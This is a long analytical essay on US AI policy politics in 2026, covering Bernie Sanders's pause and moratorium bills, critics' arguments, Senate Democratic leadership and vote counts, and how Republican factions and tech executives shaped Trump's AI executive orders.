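Leicht's warning about a pause without a treaty applies only if the bill passes, and he also says it is very unlikely to pass. One expert forecaster quoted by Understanding AI put the March bill's chance at "less than zero". If the chance is 1 percent, the effects of passage get a weight of 0.01 and the effects of failure get 0.99. The stronger Leicht's case that the bill will fail, the less his warning matters. He allows that a shock caused by AI could bring the coalition together, and the bill's chances could then rise quickly. Without such a shock, the harm has to come from the bill's failure.

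Purser says much the same of bills that mainly send a message, which she argues have only indirect effects. A moratorium led by progressives could make people see AI safety as a left-wing cause just when it needs Republican support. It could also push Republicans to think harder about AI policy. She admits that it is hard to predict which will happen. There was little sign of the first outcome by the fall of 2026, when Hawley was pressing for a vote on his own AI bill and Bannon and Sanders were attending the same conference.

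In September 2025, Leicht had argued that a popular movement could also hurt safety policy because opponents would blame every AI safety group for the worst behavior of any protester. Opponents have had incidents to cite. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted in the online forum of PauseAI, a protest group. PauseAI condemned the attack. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, had earlier parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Clips had surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He later said he regretted the words. Neither episode kept politicians away from the subject for long.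 Five months after the attack, possible presidential candidates were competing to publish AI plans.

Leicht also worried that donors who paid for a movement would make real public concern look manufactured. Senators took the opposition in 2025 seriously because they believed it was genuine. The objection seems weaker when applied to Sanders, who had a large following long before anyone spent money on AI politics.

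Leicht's point about outdated demands has held up better. Experts can revise a proposal when the technology changes, but a popular movement tends to treat revision as betrayal. He gave the example of a rule triggered by 10^25 training operations, which he said would already be unworkable. A year later, Sanders and Casar put that threshold in their bill. Developers keep changing how much computing they use for initial training, later refinement and running the finished model, so a fixed count of training operations can become a poor guide to danger.

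### Strains inside the coalition

On February 28, 2026, PauseAI and a left-leaning group called Pull the Plug held a joint protest in Britain. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who believes AI could wipe out humanity, attended and disliked most of the speeches. Understanding AI reported that he described the mood as "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing" that he did not want to support.

Some people on the labor left are uncomfortable with AI safety arguments too. Brian Merchant, who writes a newsletter about technology and labor, said that Sanders's remarks on existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". Some campaigners think companies exaggerate how fast AI is improving, and Sanders's reputation has evidently not persuaded everyone who dismisses extinction warnings as advertising. Opponents of data centers also talk most about water, an issue that some safety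 advocates consider greatly exaggerated.

Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* found little cohesion among striking Hollywood writers, towns fighting data centers and researchers who study catastrophic risk. People who defeat a data center in their own town may lose interest once it is gone. Prominent backers have also supported opposing candidates. In a North Carolina congressional primary in March, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam, while a super PAC led by Brad Carson, a prominent AI safety advocate, helped the incumbent, Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won.

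Supporters of a broad coalition say there is no alternative. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, told Transformer that AI safety would never match the industry's money and influence unless it allied with other constituencies. Existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, so Congress may take it up only alongside more popular causes. Leicht acknowledged to Transformer that there is a huge gap in understanding between AI insiders and everyone else, and that he has no solution to it.

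Another commenter at Asterisk defended the March bill as a way to introduce people worried about jobs or the environment to the larger risks. The commenter compared it to the campaign for more housing, which unites developers and libertarians with socialists who can't stand them. But those groups all want more housing, whereas Merchant doubted that the head of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, could clearly state their goals for AI policy.

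### Disclosure first, then audits

Skeptics have their own proposals. Leicht would start with transparency, safety reporting and whistleblower protections, while governments hire people who can understand what companies report. The next step is a market of independent auditors under close government supervision. Lawmakers would then write targeted rules to fix the problems the audits found. He thinks the plan could be in place within months to years. Purser would have Congress fund an AI safety institute that can require evaluations of frontier models. Congress would also pass chip controls and whistleblower protections without the other conditions in the Sanders bill. Moderate lawmakers could sponsor any of these measures without defending a moratorium.

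Pause supporters answer that modest proposals have already failed. They point to SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to have safety plans, outside audits and a way to shut a model down. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after AI companies fought it. If the industry fights a light rule that hard, they say, advocates might as well ask for a strict one. One veto can't show that, because a stricter bill might have lost by more. Newsom also signed audit legislation two years later. Safety groups themselves attacked the moderate lawmaker in the case of the Trahan draft, which does not encourage others to try.

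Their other complaint is harder to answer. If an audit found that a model was too dangerous to build, someone would need the power to stop it. Leicht leaves his targeted rules unspecified because he thinks nobody knows enough yet to write them. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years would probably think this approach would reveal the danger too late.

The two sides have moved closer since the spring. In September, after several company leaders called for a slower pace, Leicht and Singer set out what an agreed slowdown would need. Companies would have to agree on a standard, let outside evaluators check that they met it, and get the government to remove legal barriers to coordination and bind any company that refused. This is much stronger than disclosure. It differs from Sanders's approach mainly in starting with the industry's consent, but it also needs Washington's support,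 and Leicht thought Trump was uninterested and Congress unlikely to act in time. Since this incremental plan depends on the same president and Senate as Sanders's approach, it is not obviously easier to carry out.

### The factual questions behind the dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions that evidence can help to answer.

1. Who holds power over AI policy? Leicht's case rests on moderate senators and party leaders who can ignore a popular colleague. Sanders's supporters think those people will follow their voters, and that he can reach the voters.
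2. Do endorsements persuade anyone? Sanders may win people over to AI safety, or he may mostly reach those who already agree with him and put Republicans off.
3. Do radical bills help moderate ones? Leicht says the moratorium can't make a milder version look reasonable because no moderate is offering one. Supporters expect the fear of a ban to make audits and licensing easier to accept.
4. What do elections reward? Candidates who called for pauses in 2026 may have won because of it, in spite of it, or for reasons that had nothing to do with AI.
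5. Who gets laws passed? Skeptics expect the answer to be patient legislators with modest bills and the right committee seats. If famous advocates turn out to have changed what those bills contained, or when they passed, the skeptics have underrated them.

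## Popularity and power in the Democratic Party: Bernie Sanders and AI

Few national politicians are as popular as Bernie Sanders, but the candidate he backed for leader of the Senate Democrats lost 38 to 12 on December 1, 2026. If moderate senators and party leaders decide what happens to AI bills, as Leicht argues, Sanders's popularity matters only when it changes how they act. His record in Congress, his colleagues' reactions to his AI bills and the posts he will hold in 2027 suggest that his popularity influences them less than his supporters hope.

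### How popular is he?

YouGov's *Favorability of Democrats* (2025) found that 50 percent of adult citizens had a favorable opinion of Sanders in March 2025 and 38 percent had an unfavorable one. Among the Democratic figures in that survey, only Barack Obama did better. An undated poll by the progressive firm Data for Progress put Sanders at 48 percent favorable and 41 percent unfavorable. The newsletter author ettingermentum wrote in *Why Bernie Sanders is So Popular* that this made him the only national leader of the party whom more voters liked than disliked.

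By late December 2025, Sanders's net favorability was down to one point, though he was still the only politician in YouGov's poll with a rating above zero (YouGov, 2025). YouGov's poll from nine months earlier had a different format, so the two polls don't prove that he lost eleven points. In June 2026 he again had the highest net favorability of the people YouGov (2026) asked about.

Sanders stands out partly because Americans dislike nearly every other politician. The polling analyst Morris (2026) asked people that same month to rate 19 politicians and party organizations on a 100-point scale. Sanders averaged 45, second to Obama, the only one above 50. Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York City, got 44. The Democratic Party, which Sanders is trying to change, got 43, only two points below him.

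Sanders is also unusually well known. In the March 2025 survey, 12 percent of people had no opinion of him, compared with 49 percent for Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona. Among people who did have an opinion, 57 percent liked Sanders and 52 percent liked Kelly, so much of Sanders's lead in overall favorability comes from being better known. Opinions of Sanders are also strong on both sides, with 27 percent viewing him very favorably and 25 percent very unfavorably.

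Schumer will be majority leader despite his unpopularity, which shows how little a Senate leader needs to be liked. In YouGov's December 2025 poll, his net approval among Americans was -38 points, the worst of the four leaders in Congress. Even among Democrats, only 33 percent viewed him favorably and 31 percent unfavorably in a CNN poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Voters Sour on Democratic Party, But Not Its Rising Leaders*.

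The Democratic Party's image has improved since the midterms. By the end of November 2026, 41 percent of Americans viewed Democrats in Congress favorably and 50 percent unfavorably, according to YouGov's *Congressional Democrats are becoming less unpopular* (2026). That rating is still poor, but Democratic senators, who have just won 56 seats, have less reason to think they need Sanders's popularity.

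### What he has passed

By his first presidential campaign, in 2016, Sanders had spent 25 years in Congress and had been the main sponsor of three bills that became law. One adjusted benefits for disabled veterans to the cost of living, and the other two named post offices in Vermont.

Political scientists have a standard measure for comparing records like this, the Legislative Effectiveness Score, created by Craig Volden of the University of Virginia and Alan Wiseman of Vanderbilt University. It measures how far members of Congress get the bills they sponsor through five stages: introduction, action in committee, action beyond committee, passage by the chamber and enactment. A commemorative bill, such as one that names a post office, earns 1 point at each stage it reaches. A substantive bill earns 5, or 10 if Congressional Quarterly covered it in its yearly review of Congress.

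For each stage, Volden and Wiseman divide the member's points by the points of everyone in the chamber. They then average the five shares and multiply by the number of members, N:

score = (N / 5) × the sum, over the five stages, of (member's points ÷ all members' points)

The average member therefore scores 1 in each two-year Congress. Members of the majority, committee chairs and long-serving members usually score higher, so Volden and Wiseman also compare each member with others in a similar position.

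The formula gives much more credit for the late stages because few bills reach them. As an invented example, suppose 100 senators together earn 20,000 points for introducing bills and 500 for enacting them. Introducing a bill worth 10 points adds 10 ÷ 20,000 × 20, or 0.01, to the sponsor's score. Enacting it adds 10 ÷ 500 × 20, or 0.4, 40 times as much. Sanders's superintelligence bill has earned credit only for introduction. If his veterans' bill counts as substantive, his three laws from those 25 years earned 7 points at the last stage, fewer than one significant law would have.

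Sanders's low score leaves out much of what he has done. Members get no credit for amendments, and between 1995 and 2007 Sanders passed more amendments by recorded vote than anyone else in the House, mostly while Republicans controlled it. The original score also excludes deals that become law as part of another member's bill. In 2014 Sanders and the Republican senator John McCain negotiated a major expansion of veterans' health care, but Congress passed it as part of a bill that a House Republican had introduced on another subject. Volden and Wiseman's research center later added a second version of the score that credits members for language enacted in other members' bills.

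Neither version measures agenda setting, which is the main influence on AI that Sanders's supporters claim for him. If his early support for a data-center moratorium helped a state pass one, the state's legislators would get credit for the law, and Sanders's score would not change.

Democrats have also rejected Sanders's amendments when they thought passing them would endanger a deal. In August 2022, he tried to add a larger child tax credit to the Inflation Reduction Act, the party's main climate and health bill. Nearly every Democratic senator supported the policy, but they feared that any change would sink the bill, and the amendment failed 97 to 1. A senator who privately agrees with Sanders about superintelligence might likewise vote against a ban if it threatened a bipartisan testing law.

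### How Democrats received his AI bills

Mark Warner and John Fetterman condemned the data-center moratorium in March 2026, with Warner calling the idea "idiocy". Fetterman regularly opposes the party's left wing, so his opposition is weak evidence of what other Democrats think. Warner's opposition matters more because he was the kind of moderate whom supporters of stricter rules would need to win over.

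Sanders also criticized the party's leaders. When a reporter at the press conference for the bill asked whether Democrats were taking the threat of AI seriously enough, he said the leadership was not taking it "anywhere near as seriously as it should". He suspected that money was the reason, since a billionaire could respond to any challenge with a $20 million ad campaign.

Even Sanders's allies on the left adopted only parts of his program. Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* listed five progressives who were shaping a tougher Democratic position on AI in late May: Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez, Ro Khanna, Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and Graham Platner, then a Senate candidate in Maine. Khanna called data centers largely "extractive" but would not support a moratorium on building them. Warren proposed taxing AI companies and data centers, which would raise the cost of building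 without stopping it. Platner had not yet released an AI policy.

Khanna had changed his position by August, when he told Axios that he supported a pause on data centers in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. All three are swing states where residents were fighting the projects, so he may have been responding to those voters as much as to Sanders.

Sanders's superintelligence bill in September had no publicly reported cosponsor in the Senate. Cosponsors don't give a bill any procedural advantage, but cosponsoring is an easy way for senators to show support. The lack of cosponsors therefore suggests that his fame has not won over many of his colleagues on this issue. The November elections may bring him more support. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor*, wrote that the idea was gaining ground among rising progressives, citing Senator-elect Abdul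 El-Sayed.

### Two readings of the silence in August

The likely presidential candidates were more careful than Warner. In Axios's August survey, none of them supported Sanders's call to halt AI development, but almost none attacked it. Those who did not reply included Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg.

Supporters can read this as a sign of strength. A call to halt a technology that the stock market depends on would once have invited ridicule, but ambitious Democrats were now unwilling to ridicule it, presumably because they expected primary voters to side with Sanders. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, even called it "a big strategic error" for Democrats not to own the issue, and warned that JD Vance could embarrass them by backing a data-center moratorium first.

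Skeptics can point out that the candidates had no reason to attack a proposal that wasn't advancing. They could safely stay silent because nobody was about to make them vote on it. Politicians also often ignore reporters' surveys, so some of those who didn't reply may have had no strategy.

The replies from Sanders's allies support the skeptics, because Ocasio-Cortez and Khanna were as free as anyone to endorse a halt and neither reply did. Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed out that the congresswoman was leading the moratorium bill in the House, but would not comment on halting the technology. Khanna said that he had discussed AI with Pope Leo and that companies should develop it in accordance with the pope's teaching, but did not say whether he supported a halt.

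Several others changed the subject to electricity. The offices of Cory Booker of New Jersey and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland cited a bill to make data centers cover their own energy costs. A spokesperson for Kelly said communities that don't want data centers shouldn't have them. Chris Murphy of Connecticut was harsher about the industry. His office sent an essay in which he dismissed talk of ethical AI as "whitewash", but he did not endorse a halt either.

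Carlson suspected that the candidates were waiting for the midterms before taking clearer positions. If they had secretly agreed with Sanders and only feared being first, some should have joined him once he introduced a bill and voters turned against data centers. But in most of the plans they released in September, they asked for less than he did. Van Hollen wrote his November plan when he needed progressive votes, yet *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) does not list a pause among its main proposals. So the candidates' silence probably protected Sanders from ridicule but did not bring him any votes. Warner's insult in March isn't a fair baseline for measuring change, because he was talking about data centers and was not among the likely candidates quoted in August.

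### The vote for leader

Van Hollen's challenge to Schumer gave Sanders a chance to help change who controls the Senate floor. Van Hollen promised to advance bipartisan AI bills that would require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and hold developers liable for the harm their products cause. He also wanted a bipartisan joint committee on AI.

The ballot was secret, so only some of Van Hollen's 12 supporters are known. *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer* (Lee, 2026) reported that Peter Welch of Vermont and Ed Markey of Massachusetts had said they voted for him. *Chuck Schumer Defeats Van Hollen to Stay Senate Dem Leader* (Nau, 2026) reported that Sanders, El-Sayed and two other newcomers, Peggy Flanagan of Minnesota and Troy Jackson of Maine, had backed Van Hollen's campaign. The reported votes total 50, but the new caucus will have 56 members, so several apparently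 chose neither man or did not vote.

The figure of 12 does not measure how many Democrats agree with Sanders about AI. Van Hollen's campaign was largely about replacing an old leadership with a more combative one, and Nau noted that Van Hollen, Sanders and El-Sayed had all criticized Israel's conduct of the war in Gaza. A senator could also want strict AI rules and still prefer Schumer, whose supporters included Richard Blumenthal, then pressing for a vote on his own AI bill with Hawley.

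The result shows that Sanders can't choose his party's leader, even after an election in which progressives did well. *'Thank You Bernie'* (2026), a sympathetic Common Dreams article published the day after the election, reports that organizers gave him much of the credit for those wins. He may gain more from the new senators over several years than he did in this vote, particularly if those who supported Van Hollen win reelection and gain seniority.

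### What his leadership post controls

Two days after the vote, Schumer named Sanders Chair of Outreach and Warner Vice Chair of the Conference, according to the Senate Democratic Caucus' *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress* (2026). The conference is made up of all Senate Democrats and the independents who sit with them.

Sanders has been Chair of Outreach since late 2016. The job is to connect the caucus with activists, unions and other groups outside Congress, which suits someone with a large following. It gives him a place in leadership meetings, where he can argue for an AI bill, but not the power to bring one to a vote. Warner's post as vice chair is also mostly advisory, and it doesn't let him stop a bill that Schumer, who leads the conference, wants to bring up. To block Sanders, Warner would have to vote no or persuade others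 to, as any senator can.

Other people on the team have more to do with legislation. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, the elected whip, counts votes and tries to keep Democrats together. Warren will chair the Steering Committee, which Senate Democrats have traditionally used to assign members to committees. That could matter for AI if she helps allies get seats on the Commerce Committee.

Schumer could have punished Sanders for supporting his opponent but did not. Leadership seats were not scarce, however. The leadership will have 16 people, more than a quarter of the caucus: the three elected leaders, the 12 senators Schumer named and a representative of the new members. Booker and Murphy, who avoided endorsing a halt in August, are among them.

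### The committee he will chair

Sanders is likely to return as chair of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP), according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026). This would be his most useful office because he could call hearings, direct a professional staff and decide which of the committee's bills get a vote.

His superintelligence bill won't be one of them unless he rewrites it. The Senate normally refers a bill to the committee responsible for its main subject, and it sent this one to Commerce. Based on seniority, the next Commerce chair will probably be Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat there under Cruz. Her best-known AI bill, from 2024, was much less restrictive than a ban: it would have written into law a federal institute that tests models and develops voluntary standards.

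HELP does have a claim to some AI bills, such as those about AI replacing workers, monitoring them or treating patients. Sanders has already used jobs to draw attention to AI. His office warned in an October 2025 report that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs, according to Gioino. A narrower bill on workers would probably get further than the ban, because Sanders could give it a hearing and a committee vote himself.

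Sanders can also call the heads of AI companies to testify. If they refuse, he will need a majority vote of the HELP Committee to issue a subpoena, according to Jenner & Block. Democrats will have a majority on the committee, so he can win that vote without Republicans if the Democrats stay united. The Commerce Committee can skip the vote if its senior Republican agrees. Either committee could change its rules in January.

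Sanders has used this power before. In July 2024, when he last chaired HELP, the committee voted 20 to 1 to subpoena Ralph de la Torre, the chief executive of a bankrupt hospital chain. De la Torre did not appear, and the Senate unanimously asked federal prosecutors to charge him with contempt. If an AI executive defied a subpoena in 2027, the Justice Department, which answers to Trump, would decide whether to prosecute.

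Hearings and investigations can change companies' behavior even when no law is passed. In early 2024 Sanders investigated the price of asthma inhalers, and within about two months three of the four biggest manufacturers said they would cap many patients' costs at $35 a month. He deserves some of the credit, though a change in the rebates drug companies owe Medicaid had also given them a reason to cut prices. Shaming an AI company into giving up its next model would be much harder, because the company could fall behind a competitor.

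### Counting votes with 56 seats

The four Republicans needed to end debate and the eleven needed to override a veto are minimums, because they assume that every Democrat agrees. Each Democrat who refuses has to be replaced by another Republican. If *d* Democrats defect:

- Republicans needed to end debate = 60 − (56 − d) = 4 + d
- Republicans needed to override a veto = 67 − (56 − d) = 11 + d

| Democrats who defect | Republicans needed to end debate | Republicans needed to override a veto |
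|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 6 | 13 |
| 10 | 14 | 21 |
| 20 | 24 | 31 |

If Warner and Fetterman were the only members of the Democratic caucus to vote against a Sanders bill, he would need six Republicans to end debate, which is imaginable for a modest bill. To override a Trump veto, he would need 13 of the 44 Republicans, assuming every senator votes.

The table overstates Sanders's starting support because it counts all 56 Democrats as votes for him. A ban that no other senator has publicly sponsored starts with far fewer certain votes. With 15 Democrats, he could not reach 60 even if every Republican joined him. He would first have to win over dozens of Democratic colleagues, and his relations with party leaders would matter more in doing so than his popularity with the public.

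Defections matter even without the filibuster. Vice President Vance, a Republican, would break a tie, so Democrats need 51 votes to pass a bill by simple majority and can lose no more than five of their own. The caucus now includes senators from Texas, Mississippi, South Carolina and Kansas. They might support lower electricity bills and audits of AI companies, but they would find it much harder to vote for a pause with prison sentences.

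### An emergency without emergency powers

On December 2, the day after Schumer won, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. He acknowledged that people would call him an alarmist but said he "would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). He cited the midterm results and warnings from AI researchers and executives.

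The declaration had no legal force. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, only the president can formally declare a national emergency, which unlocks special powers that Congress has granted in other laws. No vote followed Sanders's speech. His superintelligence bill had not advanced since September, Gioino reported, and he planned to bring it back in January.

Gioino compared the speech to one Sanders gave in December 2010, when he held the Senate floor for more than eight and a half hours to protest a deal that extended tax cuts for the wealthy. The 2010 speech made him nationally famous and later became a book. Congress passed the deal anyway, and the president signed it a week after the speech. The episode shows that attention does not always win votes, but the speech also helped build the following that now lets Sanders draw attention to AI.

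### What Democrats plan for 2027

Schumer set out the party's agenda on December 7, a day after announcing that he would retire when his term ends in early 2029. He said in the Associated Press' *Schumer says Democrats plan bills on stock trading, healthcare, tariffs* (2026) that the agenda came from meetings with current and incoming Democratic senators while he was campaigning to remain leader. AI regulation was not among the first bills, which would raise the minimum wage, restore health insurance tax credits, repeal Trump's tariffs, end the war with Iran and ban stock trading by government officials.

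Schumer wants committee chairs to write bills on "everything from AI guardrails to expanded Medicare benefits" within six months (Nichols, 2026, *Schumer's Project 2029*). *Schumer Lays Out Senate Democrats' 2027 Agenda* (Rainey, 2026) lists AI regulation first among the subjects that need longer negotiation. Sanders had complained in March that the leadership wasn't taking AI seriously, and nine months later Schumer promised legislation on it. But Schumer gave the drafting to the chairs, so Cantwell will probably have more say over the main Senate bill than Sanders will.

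Schumer doesn't expect everything on his agenda to become law. He wants the party's candidates to comment on some larger proposals, such as a tax overhaul, in 2028 and to have those proposals ready for a Democratic president to sign in 2029. Sanders could use the same approach for a superintelligence ban, but he would need a nominee who agreed with him, and in August none of the likely nominees did.

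House Democrats have their own plans. According to Claims Journal, Lori Trahan's bill on independent testing will come with a second bill clarifying that companies can be held responsible when their AI systems cause harm. Zoe Lofgren of California, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, promised "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation". Greg Casar wants AI executives to testify under oath. His progressive caucus can bargain with party leaders if its members vote together, but he needs a committee chair to subpoena the executives.

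Other controversies will compete for the same hearings. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects lawmakers' statements about what they intended to investigate. The statements from November 22 and 23 focused heavily on the chipmaker Nvidia, which had just reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, after Trump pressed the board. Democrats wanted to know whether the company had broken export controls on advanced chips and what role the administration had played. Several Republicans asked similar questions, giving that investigation bipartisan support that Sanders's ban still lacks.

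## What moved the White House: Republican critics, AI executives and the president

To pass an AI law before 2029, Democrats will need some Republican votes to end debate in the Senate and many more to override a veto. Few Republicans in Congress defy Trump on subjects he cares about, including AI. He also controls what the executive branch can do without Congress, from executive orders to agreements with companies. Anyone who wants to change Republican policy therefore has to persuade Trump or find enough Republican senators who will act without him. Critics of the AI industry found enough senators once, in July 2025. Since then Trump has listened mostly to technology executives and investors, and sometimes to two of his own senior officials.

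### The Republicans on each side

Josh Hawley is the industry's most persistent Republican critic in Congress. He chairs a Judiciary subcommittee on crime until January and has used it to hold hearings on the harm chatbots do to children. Marsha Blackburn came to the subject through child safety and through Nashville's country music industry, whose singers and songwriters fear that AI will copy their voices and work. Steve Bannon, who holds no office, was Trump's chief strategist for seven months in 2017 and now hosts *War Room*, a daily show popular with Trump's most committed supporters.

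Their opponents hold more influential posts. Ted Cruz has chaired the Commerce Committee, which handles most of the important AI bills, since January 2025. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-hosts the technology podcast *All-In*, was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026. He now co-chairs the president's science council, whose members include Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and still has direct access to Trump, according to *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026).

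In January 2026 Bannon called the dispute among conservatives "by far the most brutal fight in Washington", as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*. In the 2025 essay *The Devil You Know*, Leicht argues that the "tech right" around Sacks offers Trump expertise, business ties and economic credibility, but lacks the bloc of voters that religious conservatives and populists have. Leicht therefore expected the tech right to win on questions that few people followed and to lose ground as AI became a bigger issue.

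Leicht also explains why Sacks attacks AI safety groups more often than he attacks people worried about jobs or children. The Republican Party had no "AI safety senators", so Sacks could criticize the safety groups without starting a fight inside his own party.

### The preemption fight

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's main tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Because the bill was going through budget reconciliation, the clause needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Cruz rewrote it so that states would risk losing federal broadband money if they regulated AI. Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with him, then abandoned it a day later because she thought it would not protect children and musicians. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the clause.

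That margin overstates how much senators disliked preemption. Republicans held 53 seats and the Democratic caucus 47, so if the Democrats stayed united, four Republicans were enough to remove the clause. Once four Republicans opposed it, nobody else had much to gain by defending it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Leicht thinks the tech right stayed out of the fight because it expected to lose.

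Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language again by November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. House leaders hoped to put it in the annual defense bill, which Congress always passes, but gave up in early December. About a week later, Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws. In it, he threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of funds, and told his advisers to draft a national law that would replace many of the states' rules but not their child-safety laws.

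The result was the White House's legislative framework of March 2026, which asked Congress to override state laws that placed undue burdens on AI and advised against creating a new federal regulator. In June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan offered a compromise in their draft of the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws on AI development for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and require audits of the largest developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported.

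Seventeen months after the 99-1 vote, Congress still has not overridden state AI laws. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects these varied laws to survive the midterms too, though she thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

### Why the critics can block more than they can pass

Senators who vote together to block a measure may not agree on what to pass instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 45 senators want federal licensing of AI models, 10 want to protect their states' child-safety laws, 10 object to any federal override of state law, and the other 35 favor preemption. The first three groups have 65 votes against a preemption clause. If someone then proposes federal licensing, the two groups of 10 may well join the 35 in voting no. That would leave 45 votes, 15 short of the 60 needed to end debate.

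Conservatives disagree about how to respond to AI. Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote in The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI* that he shared nearly all of Sanders's fears. But he was reluctant to ask for new regulation and wanted constitutional safeguards, such as building respect for free speech and due process into AI systems. Kendal and Sanders could have opposed the 2025 moratorium together, but they would have struggled to agree on a law.

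Leicht thinks this division gives outsiders an opening, since they can use one Republican camp to stop the other. The division protected the states in 2025, but it also protects AI companies from a strict federal law, because the tech right can stop populist bills. It gives the critics little help against an executive order, which doesn't require a vote. Bannon and Blackburn beat preemption in the Senate, yet five months later Trump ordered his administration to pursue much of it.

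Hawley's own bills show how hard it is to pass AI legislation. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to submit the most powerful models to an Energy Department testing program before release. Companies that refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill went to Cruz's committee. Leicht dismissed legislation like this as "congressional self-promotion through floating unlikely bills" and added that Hawley might behave differently if he had to govern.

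A year later Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking Senate leaders to let their AI legislation reach the floor. It was competing with dozens of AI bills that members had introduced in the two chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), but Cappelletti wrote that month that Congress had done little to rein in the industry. Leicht's prediction that the bill would not advance has been right so far, but his charge of self-promotion seems too harsh for someone who kept pressing for a vote after the publicity had passed.

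### Three phone calls in May

The best evidence of who can change Trump's mind comes from the spring of 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because it was so good at hacking. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court because the Pentagon had labeled the company a "supply chain risk". But on April 17, Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026). Bessent feared what Mythos could do to the financial system. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Wiles, who had not usually dealt with AI policy, was receptive.

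Officials then spent weeks drafting an executive order under which companies could volunteer their most advanced models for testing by national security agencies up to 90 days before release. The drafting went badly. *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (Axios, 2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said future models might go through a process "just like an FDA drug", and that Wiles and Sacks quickly played that down. Bessent privately complained that the work was too slow, according to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026).

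In the week of the planned signing, Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters sent him an open letter asking for much more. They wanted the government to test and approve powerful models before release. Trump postponed the order indefinitely on Thursday, May 21, when technology executives were already traveling to Washington for the ceremony.

Kahn (2026) writes in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Sacks had attended briefings on the order that week and had reportedly said he would not oppose it. Then he called Trump and reportedly argued that voluntary testing would work like a license in practice and that a later president could easily make it compulsory. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Zuckerberg also called Trump. Trump told reporters he did not want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China.

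This is about as close as anyone can get to seeing influence change an outcome. The order was ready, Anthropic and OpenAI favored it, and Trump halted it within hours of the calls. He may have had doubts of his own, and the accounts of what callers told him come from people with reasons to flatter or blame the callers. Still, it is hard to believe he would have let executives board planes for a ceremony he already meant to cancel.

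The next day, the Future of Life Institute published a poll in which 79 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to test AI models for safety before release, and 87 percent wanted it to have the power to block dangerous ones. The institute campaigns for such rules, so the poll's wording deserves some suspicion. But even if the true figures were much lower, most of Trump's own voters still disagreed with the three wealthy callers he sided with.

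In June Trump signed a weaker order. The Commerce Department was already testing models that companies volunteered, and it continued its reviews. By October they had covered leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). Bessent and Wiles had kept part of their plan, but Sacks and the other callers had changed its terms, which Bannon and his 60 cosigners had failed to do.

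### From an employees' letter to a "hoax"

AI company employees added to the pressure on July 28, when more than 1,100 of them published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the U.S. government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They asked for the ability to slow down but did not demand an immediate pause.

In September Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Musk backed him. In May, Musk had telephoned Trump to stop a voluntary testing scheme. He may have changed his mind about the danger after a summer of security incidents. He may also have preferred a slowdown that applied to everyone over a testing scheme that delayed individual releases.

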